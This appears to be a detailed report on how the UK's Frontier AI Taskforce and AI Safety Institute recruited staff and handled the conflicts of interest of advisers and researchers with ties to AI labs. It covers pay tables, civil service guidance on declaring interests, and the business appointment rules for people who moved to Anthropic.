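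As adviser, Clifford also had to try to sell his shares in Faculty, the consultancy that had worked for the Taskforce since September 2023. As in Hogarth's case, he could not profit from any rise in their value after he signed the agreement. Clifford, who was Hogarth's vice-chair, still held some of the shares in January 2025 but had sold them all by late February. Hogarth had sold his own Faculty shares without being required to. DSIT doesn't say when Clifford acquired his. This is less serious than it would have been for Hogarth, because advisory boards do not normally award contracts, but a published rule on standing aside would have removed the doubt.

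That January, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale reported that DSIT's register omitted Clifford's seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invests in AI (*Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*). DSIT told the newsletter that he had left the fund. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down only that week, after the newsletter had started asking questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any meetings or advised on any AI company.

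The headline's claim that Clifford "did not declare" the role is too strong. ARIA's October 2024 register lists it, although the DSIT register of the same date does not. The newsletter itself understood that he had told DSIT. Officials therefore seem to have left it out, and did not answer the newsletter's questions about why. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, had told MPs that Clifford had declared his interests and agreed steps to manage them, and that these were on the government's website (Clark (2025), in *Matt Clifford*).

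Democracy for Sale later used a freedom of information request to get a fuller list, which showed that Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies (Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*). This may be less of a concern than the number suggests, because a firm that backs companies at the very start collects many small stakes, and a lot of start-ups fail. But having so many stakes also makes recusal harder, because someone can hardly stand aside whenever a policy might help one of 449 companies. Outsiders could not judge the problem while DSIT withheld the list.

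### The move to Anthropic

Clifford left the adviser post at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons, and Jade Leung succeeded him (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). On 2 September 2026 it became public that Clifford was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to continue chairing ARIA, which had a commercial licence with Anthropic (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, 2026). McDonald later told MPs that officials had known of his plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August.

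Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who now chaired the Commons committee, called the combination "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two days later, Clifford decided to give up the ARIA post, but agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of impropriety.

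Neither Onwurah's letter nor McDonald's reply mentions the Institute's advisory board. ARIA's January 2026 register still lists Clifford as the board's vice-chair, but it also lists the adviser post he had left months earlier, so the entry may be out of date. If he was still on the board in September 2026, an Anthropic executive was advising the Institute, which tests Anthropic's models, in the same month that the company declined to submit one. The government could settle the matter by publishing the names of the board's members and the dates they joined and left.

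## Recruiting the research team, June 2023 to late 2024

The advisory board's members had other jobs, but the Taskforce needed people who could test AI models full-time. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join the ministry. In its first progress report, the Taskforce quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as saying in May 2023 that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth wanted to prove him wrong before the Bletchley summit in November.

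The lack of expertise had probably already caused one mistake. After the labs promised early access to their models, officials asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a lab's most valuable secret. The labs would not consider it, as people who had worked at one might have predicted. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government dropped the request once it was clear that its tests could work through a chat interface, and officials privately conceded that they should never have asked.

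### A public appeal and private networks

Hogarth began recruiting on Twitter in June 2023, inviting AI specialists and safety researchers from anywhere in the world to get in touch if they wanted to build up the government's knowledge of AI safety. He mentioned the £100 million budget and the coming summit, and linked to a Google form for registering interest. Somebody unconnected with the Taskforce then reposted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting that Hogarth seemed to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

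The repost doesn't show that the Taskforce recruited through the movement, because Hogarth didn't write it and anybody could fill in the form. His own appeal to "safety researchers" matters more, because it was likely to attract the safety community first. In 2023 people who called themselves safety researchers mostly worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, while those who studied biased or unreliable software more often spoke of AI ethics or responsible AI. The government doesn't seem to have published how many people filled in the form, how many of them it hired, or how it chose the first few.

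By July, Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring together. Hogarth later recalled that one potential recruit told them they might get some good people, but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving accepted a job that December.

Personal contacts helped too. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report that AI researchers there had, without the Taskforce's knowledge, been telling people they knew to join. He added that others had used up goodwill with the heads of their companies to promote its work. Hiring through contacts is common in a small field, but people tend to recommend those who think as they do.

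The early team also had ties to Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the advisory board. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. David Krueger, one of the first academics to join, had gone to Montreal to study under Bengio. There is no evidence that these ties got anybody a job, but they make it harder to treat the three men's agreement about AI risk as three independent opinions.

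In the second report, Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government "the hardest challenge" the Taskforce had faced. He admitted that the Taskforce could not match the labs on pay and said it would "compete on mission" instead. It offered researchers the chance to join the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. He also promised them the resources they would find at a leading lab, including access to the labs' models and a share of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer the government was building in Bristol.

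By then the Taskforce was advertising on LinkedIn for senior research engineers and senior software engineers, though it still used a Google form for other applicants. It wanted people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work", according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The same adverts also required detailed knowledge of how to train and test large models.

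In May 2024 the Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people who did not want to move to London.

### Pay, contracts and selection

An advert from summer 2024 shows most clearly how the AI Safety Institute hired once it had settled down. The job was for a research engineer, who would build the software that researchers use to run tests. Applicants had until 28 August to send a CV and a statement of up to 500 words explaining why they wanted to join, which technical projects the government most needed in the next few months, and how they would advance those projects.

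Officials assessed applications as they came in. Candidates who passed the first sift could then expect some or all of these stages:

1. A coding test, to finish within 72 hours
2. A first interview
3. A technical test to do at home
4. A formal interview about that test
5. A third interview
6. A final interview

This resembles hiring at a technology company. A well-connected applicant would have had to write working code, which counts against the idea that the Institute simply gave jobs to friends. But the advert dates from more than a year after the first hires, and it's unclear whether those hires went through a similar process.

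The contract lasted 12 to 24 months, and the advert labelled it "not fair and open", a technical term meaning that the Institute was using an exception to the usual hiring rules that covers temporary jobs of up to two years. The Institute still advertised the job publicly and tested applicants, so there was a competition of some kind. The exception let it hire faster, but the appointment didn't carry the usual legal guarantee of a fair competition, and staff who wanted to stay permanently would generally have had to compete again.

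Staff pay combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which the AI Security Institute says staff can spend however they like. At the lower end, the allowance doubled what the ministry would otherwise have paid. A later advert, *Research Engineer* (2026), lists the same totals for the same grades.

| Grade and year | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
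| Level 4 minimum, 2024 | £42,495 | £42,505 | £85,000 |
| Level 4 minimum, 2026 | £47,355 | £37,645 | £85,000 |
| Level 6 maximum, 2024 | £68,770 | £66,230 | £135,000 |
| Level 6 maximum, 2026 | £74,605 | £60,395 | £135,000 |

The base salaries rose between the two adverts, but the Institute cut the allowance by the same amount. A new recruit in 2026 therefore got the same pay as one in 2024, despite two years of inflation and much stronger competition for AI researchers. Only the employer's pension contribution increased, because it depends on the base salary. At the bottom of level 4, the contribution rose from about £11,500 to about £13,700 a year. The 2026 scale also has a junior grade starting at £65,000 and a top grade of £145,000.

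Even £145,000 is far below what the labs pay. The Star reports that many of the staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some described their time at the Institute as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American on the staff, chose the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. He leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

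The pay also affected who applied. Lab researchers had to give up a lot of money for a job that might last only a year, and those who thought AI could cause a catastrophe had a stronger reason to do that than those who thought it was a useful but overhyped tool. The Taskforce could therefore have ended up with many people worried about catastrophic risk without asking applicants what they believed. This applies less to academics, because £85,000 would have been a pay rise for most British university researchers below the rank of professor.

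Nationality was less of an obstacle than in most government jobs. In 2024 the Institute encouraged people who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules to apply, because it might be able to bring them in on loan from their current employer or through another organisation. Some researchers may therefore have worked at the Institute without being its employees.

Security vetting could take longer to arrange. The 2024 job required only a criminal record check and the government's baseline checks. For roles that need more, the AI Security Institute says the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level at least ten. Someone who had just arrived from California would usually have had to wait before doing the most sensitive work.

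### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. In September 2023 he introduced the total tentatively, writing "if this is our metric for state capacity". By October he described it as something the Taskforce had promised to be accountable for, and in February 2024 he called it the Institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

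| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| End of 2024 | Not given | Target of 50–60, result unclear |

The team's combined experience grew by about 100 years in the seven weeks before the summit and by only 18 in the three months after it. Some people left in those three months, and Hogarth wrote that he had used the period to "consolidate" the team. If all 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged just over seven years each.

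The Taskforce never seems to have published a definition of the experience it counted in that average. Seven years before January 2024 was early 2017, before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Very few people had worked on anything like a frontier model for that long, so the Taskforce must have counted earlier and more general work on machine learning. It is also unclear whether it counted the full careers of professors who worked for it part-time.

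The measure has some merit because it directly addresses the complaint in June 2023 that nobody in government understood the technology. A department also cannot raise it quickly by hiring new graduates, as it could with a headcount.

But the total leaves out much of the expertise the Institute needed. By 2024 it had research groups working on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, autonomous systems and effects on society. The total doesn't count a virologist who can tell whether a chatbot's instructions would work, an intelligence officer who has spent 20 years studying hackers, or a sociologist who knows how people use software. Davies would have added very little to it. It also treats one researcher with ten years of experience as equal to ten researchers with one year each, although the ten could probably run more tests.

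The people who added most to the number came from the big labs, a few university groups and the safety nonprofits that had worked on advanced models, so anyone trying to raise it would have recruited there. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that his early researchers had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and three groups in the safety community (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety). He didn't say how many came from each, so it's unclear whether the safety community supplied most of the team or only a few of its members.

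The 2024 advert instead mentions senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, start-ups and the government, and machine-learning professors from Oxford and Cambridge, but no safety nonprofits. The team may have changed as it grew, or the Institute may have thought the companies' names would attract more applicants.

In May 2024 Hogarth stopped giving the total. He instead reported headcount and finished work, such as Inspect, the Institute's free software for running evaluations. The Institute had added at least eight researchers since February, a little over two a month. At that rate it would have ended the year with just under 50, so it needed to hire slightly faster to meet even the lower end of its target.

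It's unclear whether the Institute met the target. *Our First Year*, a review published in November 2024 by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that staff had evaluated 16 models. It gave no headcount and ended by inviting people to apply. The Institute certainly passed the target later, since it now reports more than 100 technical staff on its website. *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a Cooperative AI Foundation announcement about one of the Institute's strategists, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over about two years to 2026. That figure presumably includes people who do no research.

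### The senior recruits

Three of the five best-known early recruits were academics. Yarin Gal, the first research director, headed a machine-learning group at Oxford. Hogarth still listed him as a research director in May 2024, but the AI Security Institute no longer lists him among its leaders and doesn't seem to have announced when he left.

David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit and left after about six months. Of the five, he has spoken most openly about extinction. He told Canadian MPs that he was already worried in 2012 that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He said he had hoped experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but found that almost nobody had thought about it and that researchers feared raising it would harm their careers. The Citizens later criticised the funding behind his work.

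Krueger now teaches at the University of Montreal and Mila, where he works on reducing the risk of extinction, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian body that funds his post. He also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about the risks of AI (Democracy Now!'s *David Krueger*). He was at the Taskforce for only half a year, so his influence there would have come through the initial plan.

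Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined in early 2024 to lead the work on AI's effects on society, as Rumman Chowdhury's short spell as a research director ended. He had begun working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. He is the only one of the first research directors still in the post, and he still runs his Oxford laboratory. The Institute is still recruiting senior researchers from the labs; Pawan Mudigonda, another current research director, came from Google DeepMind.

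Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023. Her background was in policy. She had a doctorate in AI governance from Oxford, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025), and at OpenAI she had led work on regulation and on safety procedures for future models. TIME's profile *Jade Leung* reported that she took a big pay cut to join the government. She told the magazine that a public body that represents people should decide how to govern AI, rather than the companies that develop it.

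The Institute made Leung its chief technology officer in May 2024. In August 2025 she also became Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI adviser, splitting her time between Downing Street and the Institute and answering to both Starmer and the Technology Secretary, as Markson reported. When she stepped down from both jobs in September 2026, citing personal circumstances, the AI minister credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

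For about a year, a former OpenAI manager helped run the body that tested OpenAI's models while advising the Prime Minister on how to attract AI investment. She had more opportunity than any other recruit to help her old employer. There is no sign that she did so, and she had been in public service for nearly two years when Starmer chose her. Besides her new role as the Institute's vice-chair, she advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office.

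Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth had supposedly been unable to recruit, accepted the Institute's offer in December 2023 and started in April 2024. He had worked at Google Brain and led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed method in which two AI systems argue against each other to expose errors that a human judge would otherwise miss.

Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved mainly because he thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because he thought very few senior researchers were doing technical work that could inform policy. He also felt uneasy at the labs, where safety research could speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice.

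Before accepting, Irving asked what he would do if other people were already handling evaluations. Somebody replied, "What do you think?" and he filled a whiteboard with ideas. Soon after he arrived, the Institute set up a team to work on safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. A recruit as senior and eminent as Irving evidently had a lot of freedom to shape the research.

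In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote that he had expected to give up most safety research when he left DeepMind, because he believed it fitted better inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He also thinks groupthink is one reason the companies' safety teams try only a narrow range of approaches. His earlier belief is a good example of what critics mean by cultural capture, since he arrived with his employer's assumptions and nobody had to pay him to hold them, but he dropped it while working for the government.

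People still move easily between the Institute and the safety community, in both directions. Irving left the Institute in 2026 to return to the Bay Area for family reasons, though some of its web pages still list him as chief scientist. He said he would continue to advise it, and he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to align superintelligent AI. He discussed Resolution on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. The interviewer, Tom Reed, had tested unreleased models at the Institute, then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had just joined 80,000 Hours.

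### The civil servants

Rajkumar worked as a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups before doing research in Montreal and a PhD at Cambridge. Michelle Donelan, then the Technology Secretary, recruited him as her adviser, and he helped create the summit, the Institute and the government's AI research supercomputer programme. He left in August 2024, saying he had spent two years in the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Hogarth dates Rajkumar's arrival at DSIT to April 2023, so he may have spent the earlier months at the ministry DSIT replaced.

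Rajkumar then returned to his PhD and became a visiting fellow at Oxford. He also helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

Hogarth could not have built the unit without career officials, though press coverage has focused on the researchers. In September 2023 he joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", and he gave much of the credit to Ollie Ilott, the director. Ilott had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office. Before that he led a COVID strategy team in the Cabinet Office and worked on Brexit. He had also been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank.

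Ilott led the officials who worked alongside the researchers. These officials included Nate Burnikell, who had worked on the scheme that let Ukrainian refugees live in British homes. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was the Taskforce's head of safety and later ran the Institute's technical teams and set its research strategy. Researchers from the labs and nonprofits supplied most of the programme's technical knowledge, but they shared control of it with officials. It is unclear how many of the early staff were officials, because the progress reports counted only researchers.

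No director has come from a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit. Ilott held the post for about two years. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He went back to GCHQ in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete replaced him. The directors' backgrounds limit how far the recruits' former employers could have steered the Institute, although a director who isn't a technical expert still depends on the researchers to explain what a test result means.

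Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. According to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he was responsible for both the Institute and "AI opportunities", so one official oversaw both testing AI and promoting it. In August 2026 he moved to the centre of government to lead the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ilott and Leung, who built up the Institute in its first two years, are working together again there.

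## Conflict-of-interest rules for staff from AI companies and secondees

Hogarth settled his conflicts of interest with DSIT's most senior official, and DSIT eventually published the terms. A researcher from an AI company would normally have settled theirs privately with a line manager. The Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflicts policy and, when they ended, the business appointment rules. Munby repeated this promise to the House of Lords in October 2023. According to Byline Times, The Citizens asked DSIT what the promise meant in practice but got no answer.

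DSIT does not seem to have published its own conflict-of-interest policy, but the policy's minimum contents are public because every department has to follow the central guidance, *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*. The government first issued this guidance in June 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Conflicts of Interest Good Practice Guide* (2024), so it already applied when the Taskforce began hiring. The current version dates from November 2024, so some details may have been different in 2023.

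### Declaring interests before the job starts

The guidance builds on the Civil Service Management Code, which forbids civil servants from using their position, or information gained from it, to further private interests. It covers every grade, including people on fixed-term contracts like those the Institute offered research engineers in 2024.

Candidates have to declare relevant interests before the department offers them a job, including shares in a business that their team deals with and earlier jobs that bear on the new one. They must also declare any other paid work, relevant or not. They have to consider the interests of close family and friends too, so a researcher whose partner still worked at OpenAI should have declared it. Departments follow a similar process before they accept a secondee.

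The line manager then decides whether each interest creates a conflict and, if so, what kind. A conflict is actual if the interest could impair the person's judgement now, potential if it could do so later, and perceived if a reasonable outsider might suspect a conflict. The department must remove an actual conflict by changing the person's duties, keeping them out of the decision, or having them sell the asset or give up the outside role. It can accept potential and perceived conflicts if it adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring.

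Managers should record their decisions, ideally after a colleague has checked them, and consider how they would defend those decisions to a judge. A civil servant who fails to declare a relevant interest can face disciplinary action. These rules are sensible but depend heavily on the manager's independence. In autumn 2023, the manager deciding whether a recruit could test a lab's model might also have needed that test finished before the summit.

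The guidance sets no minimum gap between working for a company and dealing with it as an official. A researcher with no shares in a lab could therefore leave it and start testing its model days later, if their manager agreed. Nigel Boardman, a lawyer who reviewed the government's standards after the Greensill lobbying scandal of 2021, had recommended that new civil servants have no dealings with their former employer for a period after joining, according to the National Audit Office. He also wanted departments to publish the material conflicts of all senior appointees. The current guidance includes neither idea in that form.

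### A researcher with shares in the lab she tests

Shares make the problem harder. A hypothetical researcher leaves a privately owned frontier lab for a two-year contract at the Institute, on £85,000 a year. The lab had promised her 12,000 shares over four years, each worth £25, and she leaves after two. Half the shares have vested, so she owns them outright. The other 6,000 would have vested at 250 a month if she had stayed. She hopes to go back one day, and the Institute asks her to test the lab's latest model.

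If she resigns from the lab, she normally loses her unvested shares and arrives with vested shares worth £150,000. If the lab seconds her instead, she remains its employee and her shares may keep vesting. She would then receive shares worth £6,250 a month, or £75,000 a year, almost as much as her government salary. After two years she would own all 12,000 shares, worth £300,000 at the original price.

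Suppose she finds that the model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The lab delays the release and its shares fall by 10%. She loses £15,000 on her vested shares, and if she is on secondment, her unvested shares lose value too.

Once she declares her shares in the lab and her wish to return to it, her manager can ask somebody else to check her work, but she still loses £15,000 if she reports the problem. Under the guidance, the manager can't just note the shares and let her carry on, because a large holding in the company she is testing is almost certainly an actual conflict. She might also have promised the lab, when she left, not to criticise it, and a form that asks about shares would not reveal this.

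Divestment removes a recruit's financial stake in the result of their work. Someone from Google DeepMind could sell shares in its parent company, Alphabet, on the stock market in a day. Shares in a private lab are much harder to sell, as Hogarth's case showed. Anthropic was still only planning to float in late October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), so someone who had joined the Taskforce with Anthropic shares in summer 2023 would by then have waited more than three years for an open market.

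Suppose our researcher has to wait nine months and the price rises to £75. She then sells for £450,000, £300,000 of which she gained while testing the company for the government. DSIT dealt with this for Hogarth by fixing his price at the start of his term. The central guidance has no such rule for staff, although a manager could ask for one. The ministry could also insist on an immediate sale, but a buyer who knew she had no choice might offer only £15 a share. She would lose £60,000, on top of a large pay cut, and might well turn the job down.

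The researcher could keep her shares for now and recuse herself from tests of the lab's models. This costs her nothing and can start on her first day. But she would also have an interest in tests of rivals' models, because a damning report on a rival could help her old lab win customers. If she recused herself from those tests too, she would have little left to do.

Recusing staff from tests of their former employer's models would deprive the Institute of their knowledge. If two of the six people testing a model's safeguards came from the lab that built it, recusal would remove a third of the team and everyone on it who had seen how that lab builds its safeguards. Instead, the two could explain the model to their colleagues, who would design the tests and judge the results. They might not be able to share everything they know, because former employees usually still owe their old company confidentiality.

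None of these measures deals with her wish to return to the lab. Even if she sold every share, she would know that the lab might offer her a bigger package in two years. It is hard to say how this would bias her. She might soften her findings to stay on good terms with the lab, or test its model as harshly as possible, since labs pay well for people who can find faults.

The safest arrangement the rules allow is for a recruit from an AI company to resign from it rather than come on secondment, avoid working on frontier labs' models until she has sold her shares at a fixed price, and then work with a colleague who checks her conclusions. The wait could last most of her contract. The Institute would have good reason to accept a less strict arrangement, and outsiders would not know if it did.

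In her September 2026 letter about Matt Clifford, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal. McDonald listed the steps that officials had agreed for Clifford, including fortnightly reports from ARIA on how it was applying them, but did not say when recusal would no longer be enough. The guidance for civil servants allows for that possibility, because it lists giving up a role as one way to remove a conflict.

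### Two employers at once

The government expects secondees to meet their home employer's standards as well as its own, which include the Civil Service Code, the business appointment rules and the Official Secrets Act. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) sets this out for digital staff. The two sets of duties conflict only when the employer has a stake in the secondee's government work.

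The business appointment rules' list of people covered includes civil servants on loan to outside organisations but not outsiders on loan to the civil service. A secondee's obligations therefore depend largely on the secondment agreement. Under the Welsh Government's policy (2026), for example, managers must supply any conditions on conflicts of interest and later jobs so that the agreement can include them. The policy also limits secondments to two years except in exceptional cases.

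DSIT does not appear to have published its secondment agreement for Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who joined the Taskforce from the Collective Intelligence Project. It is unclear who paid them, how long they stayed or what they had to recuse themselves from. Their nonprofit did not sell AI models, so their conflict of interest was much weaker than that of an engineer seconded from an AI lab would have been.

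But the nonprofit did work with labs. In October 2023, a month after the Taskforce announced the secondment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published a joint experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for a chatbot. Siddarth and Huang both worked on it. This was relevant experience for their government job, and there is no sign that it biased their work there. It was also the kind of tie that they should have declared, since Anthropic's models were among those the Taskforce wanted to test. Huang later joined Anthropic as a researcher. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether it restricted such a move.

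Yarin Gal's position was different because he kept a permanent job at Oxford while he was the Taskforce's research director. Under the central guidance, a manager must approve outside work that might affect a civil servant's job, and should look closely at any that draws on the same knowledge or skills, because this "will likely present a conflict of interest". Gal's two jobs overlapped almost completely. He was useful to the Taskforce because he led a machine-learning group at Oxford, so a strict reading of the guidance would have ruled out the people the Taskforce most wanted.

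A professor's conflicts are mostly about research money and reputation. For example, Gal's group could have applied for government grants in areas he was helping to choose, or taken funding from a lab. There is no evidence that either caused a problem. The Foreign Office has faced the same difficulty with academics it borrows as research fellows. Its guidance for them (FCDO, 2026) is meant to manage conflicts firmly without stopping the fellows or their universities from applying for Foreign Office funding.

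The Taskforce announced from the start that Gal would remain at Oxford, but it did not explain how he would divide his time or which decisions he would stay out of. The same questions apply to Chris Summerfield, who still runs his Oxford laboratory alongside his job at the Institute.

### What the public can find out about staff shares

Almost nothing is public about the shares that the Institute's staff own in frontier labs. Hogarth's holdings are partly known because he is a public appointee, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology collected his interests under a separate code for board members of public bodies. Staff come under the much narrower publication rules in the central guidance:

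| Position | What the department must publish |
|---|---|
| Permanent secretary, and senior civil servants on the department's board | Relevant interests, at least once a year |
| Other senior civil servants | Paid outside jobs only |
| Everyone below the senior civil service | Nothing about individuals |

Even a chief scientist with a large stake in a lab would have to declare it only within the department, unless they also sat on its board. No published register seems to show whether Jade Leung or Geoffrey Irving, who had both worked at frontier labs, arrived with shares or later sold any. The Institute also does not appear to explain on its website or in its job adverts how it treats shares in AI companies, though it may well have handled every case properly.

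A freedom of information request about a particular researcher's shares would probably fail, because DSIT has treated the value of a person's shareholdings as exempt personal data. It did so in its *Response* (2024) to a September 2024 request for the declarations of two outside appointees, one of them Clifford. It treated the names of officials below the senior civil service the same way. DSIT also said it held no total for the conflicts it had identified in Clifford's work on the AI action plan.

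The Institute could publish totals without naming anyone, such as how many technical staff own shares in a lab and how many have stood aside from a test. Researchers have a fair claim to privacy about their savings, and naming those with valuable shares could expose them to pressure. The totals alone would show outsiders whether staff shareholdings are a serious problem.

### Leaving for a lab

The business appointment rules cover moves from government to a company. They aim to stop officials from favouring a firm in the hope of a job, to stop them from exploiting contacts or inside information after they leave, and to stop the new employer from gaining an unfair advantage over its rivals. The last aim matters most for the Institute, because its staff may have tested unreleased models from several labs.

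How strict the rules are depends on grade. This is how they stand in the October 2025 version of *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*:

| Last grade | How long the rules apply | When the person must apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director general and above | 2 years | For every new job | Usually the Prime Minister, after advice from the Civil Service Commission |
| Deputy director and director | 2 years | If the job meets one of seven tests | The department |
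| Below deputy director | Normally 1 year | If the job meets one of seven tests | The department |

A researcher who evaluated a lab's model within the past two years would have to apply for approval before joining that lab, because one of the seven tests that decide whether someone must apply covers any official dealings with the new employer. Another covers access to sensitive commercial information about the new employer's competitors. The department can then impose a waiting period, ban lobbying or limit what the person works on. Only permanent secretaries face a standard waiting period, which is at least three months.

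The hypothetical researcher with the 6,000 shares would probably get permission to go back. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance on applying the rules, *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, a return to a former profession counts in the applicant's favour. This is reasonable, since she had most of her skills before she joined the government, but it makes the move easiest for the staff with the closest ties to a lab. She could also spend a year at a university first. The rules would then normally no longer apply to her, though she would still have to keep official secrets.

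DSIT's published decisions for 2025 include two officials who went to Anthropic. One of them, Daisy McGregor, the deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February and started in Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days later. DSIT barred her from contact with the UK government for three months and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year. It made an exception for work on the government's new memorandum of understanding with the company, which includes joint research with the Institute. After three months, she could therefore deal with the Institute, which tests Anthropic's models.

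James Lowe, DSIT's head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT told him not to use privileged information and, while he was still a civil servant, to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve the company. It listed no waiting period or lobbying ban. The difference from McGregor's case makes some sense because McGregor's new job involved dealing with governments and Lowe's did not. But a technical employee can also know things that the new employer's rivals would prefer to keep private, and a promise not to use them is hard to check.

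Neither of their job titles mentions the Institute, nor does any other entry for 2025. The next list, from DSIT (2026), covers January to March 2026 and names four people, none of whom went to a frontier lab. This is weak evidence that the Institute's staff stay away from labs, because departments publish decisions only for deputy directors and above. Judging by the base salaries in its adverts, most of the Institute's researchers are below that grade, so the lists would not show whether dozens of them had left for OpenAI or Anthropic, with or without conditions.

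Huang and Clifford are the clearest cases of people who worked with the Taskforce and later joined a frontier lab, though neither was an ordinary Taskforce employee. The best-known people to leave the Institute itself were Krueger, who went to a university, and Irving, who went to a nonprofit.

### Sunak's job at Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, who created the Taskforce as Prime Minister, also went to Anthropic, as a paid, part-time senior adviser. Ministers have their own business appointment rules, and in 2025 they still had to consult an independent body, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). ACOBA's letter to Sunak, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), dates from that September.

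The committee weighed two risks. The first was that the job might look like a reward for something Sunak had done in office. The committee found this suspicion unreasonable because his only formal meeting with Anthropic was a round table with other AI companies in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to the company. The second was that he might give Anthropic inside information or influence. His information was 14 months old and the government had changed, but the committee thought any approach he made to ministers for Anthropic would look like lobbying.

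It therefore advised that, for two years after leaving office, Sunak should not lobby the government for Anthropic, initiate contact with the government on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. It said he should advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as Prime Minister. The ban on using privileged information had no end date. Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up.

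One part of the assessment looks incomplete, because the letter never mentions the most important arrangement that Sunak's government had with Anthropic. In 2023 Sunak announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give the Frontier AI Taskforce access to their models, as the Taskforce noted in its first report. The Cabinet Office told the committee that agreements between Anthropic and the government came after Sunak's time, and it may have been right that this voluntary promise was not a formal agreement. Taking the promise into account might not have changed the advice, because Anthropic took on a burden and was paid nothing for it.

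Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits ended in July 2026, about ten months after the committee wrote to him. These rules no longer prevent him from contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf, although MPs are separately banned from paid lobbying.

### Changes to the rules since 2025

The government closed ACOBA in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, took over advising on the most senior officials, and the Prime Minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now advises on former ministers. The government also launched the Ethics and Integrity Commission that month to promote high standards in public life, according to the Cabinet Office's *New Ethics and Integrity Commission Independent Members Appointed* (2026).

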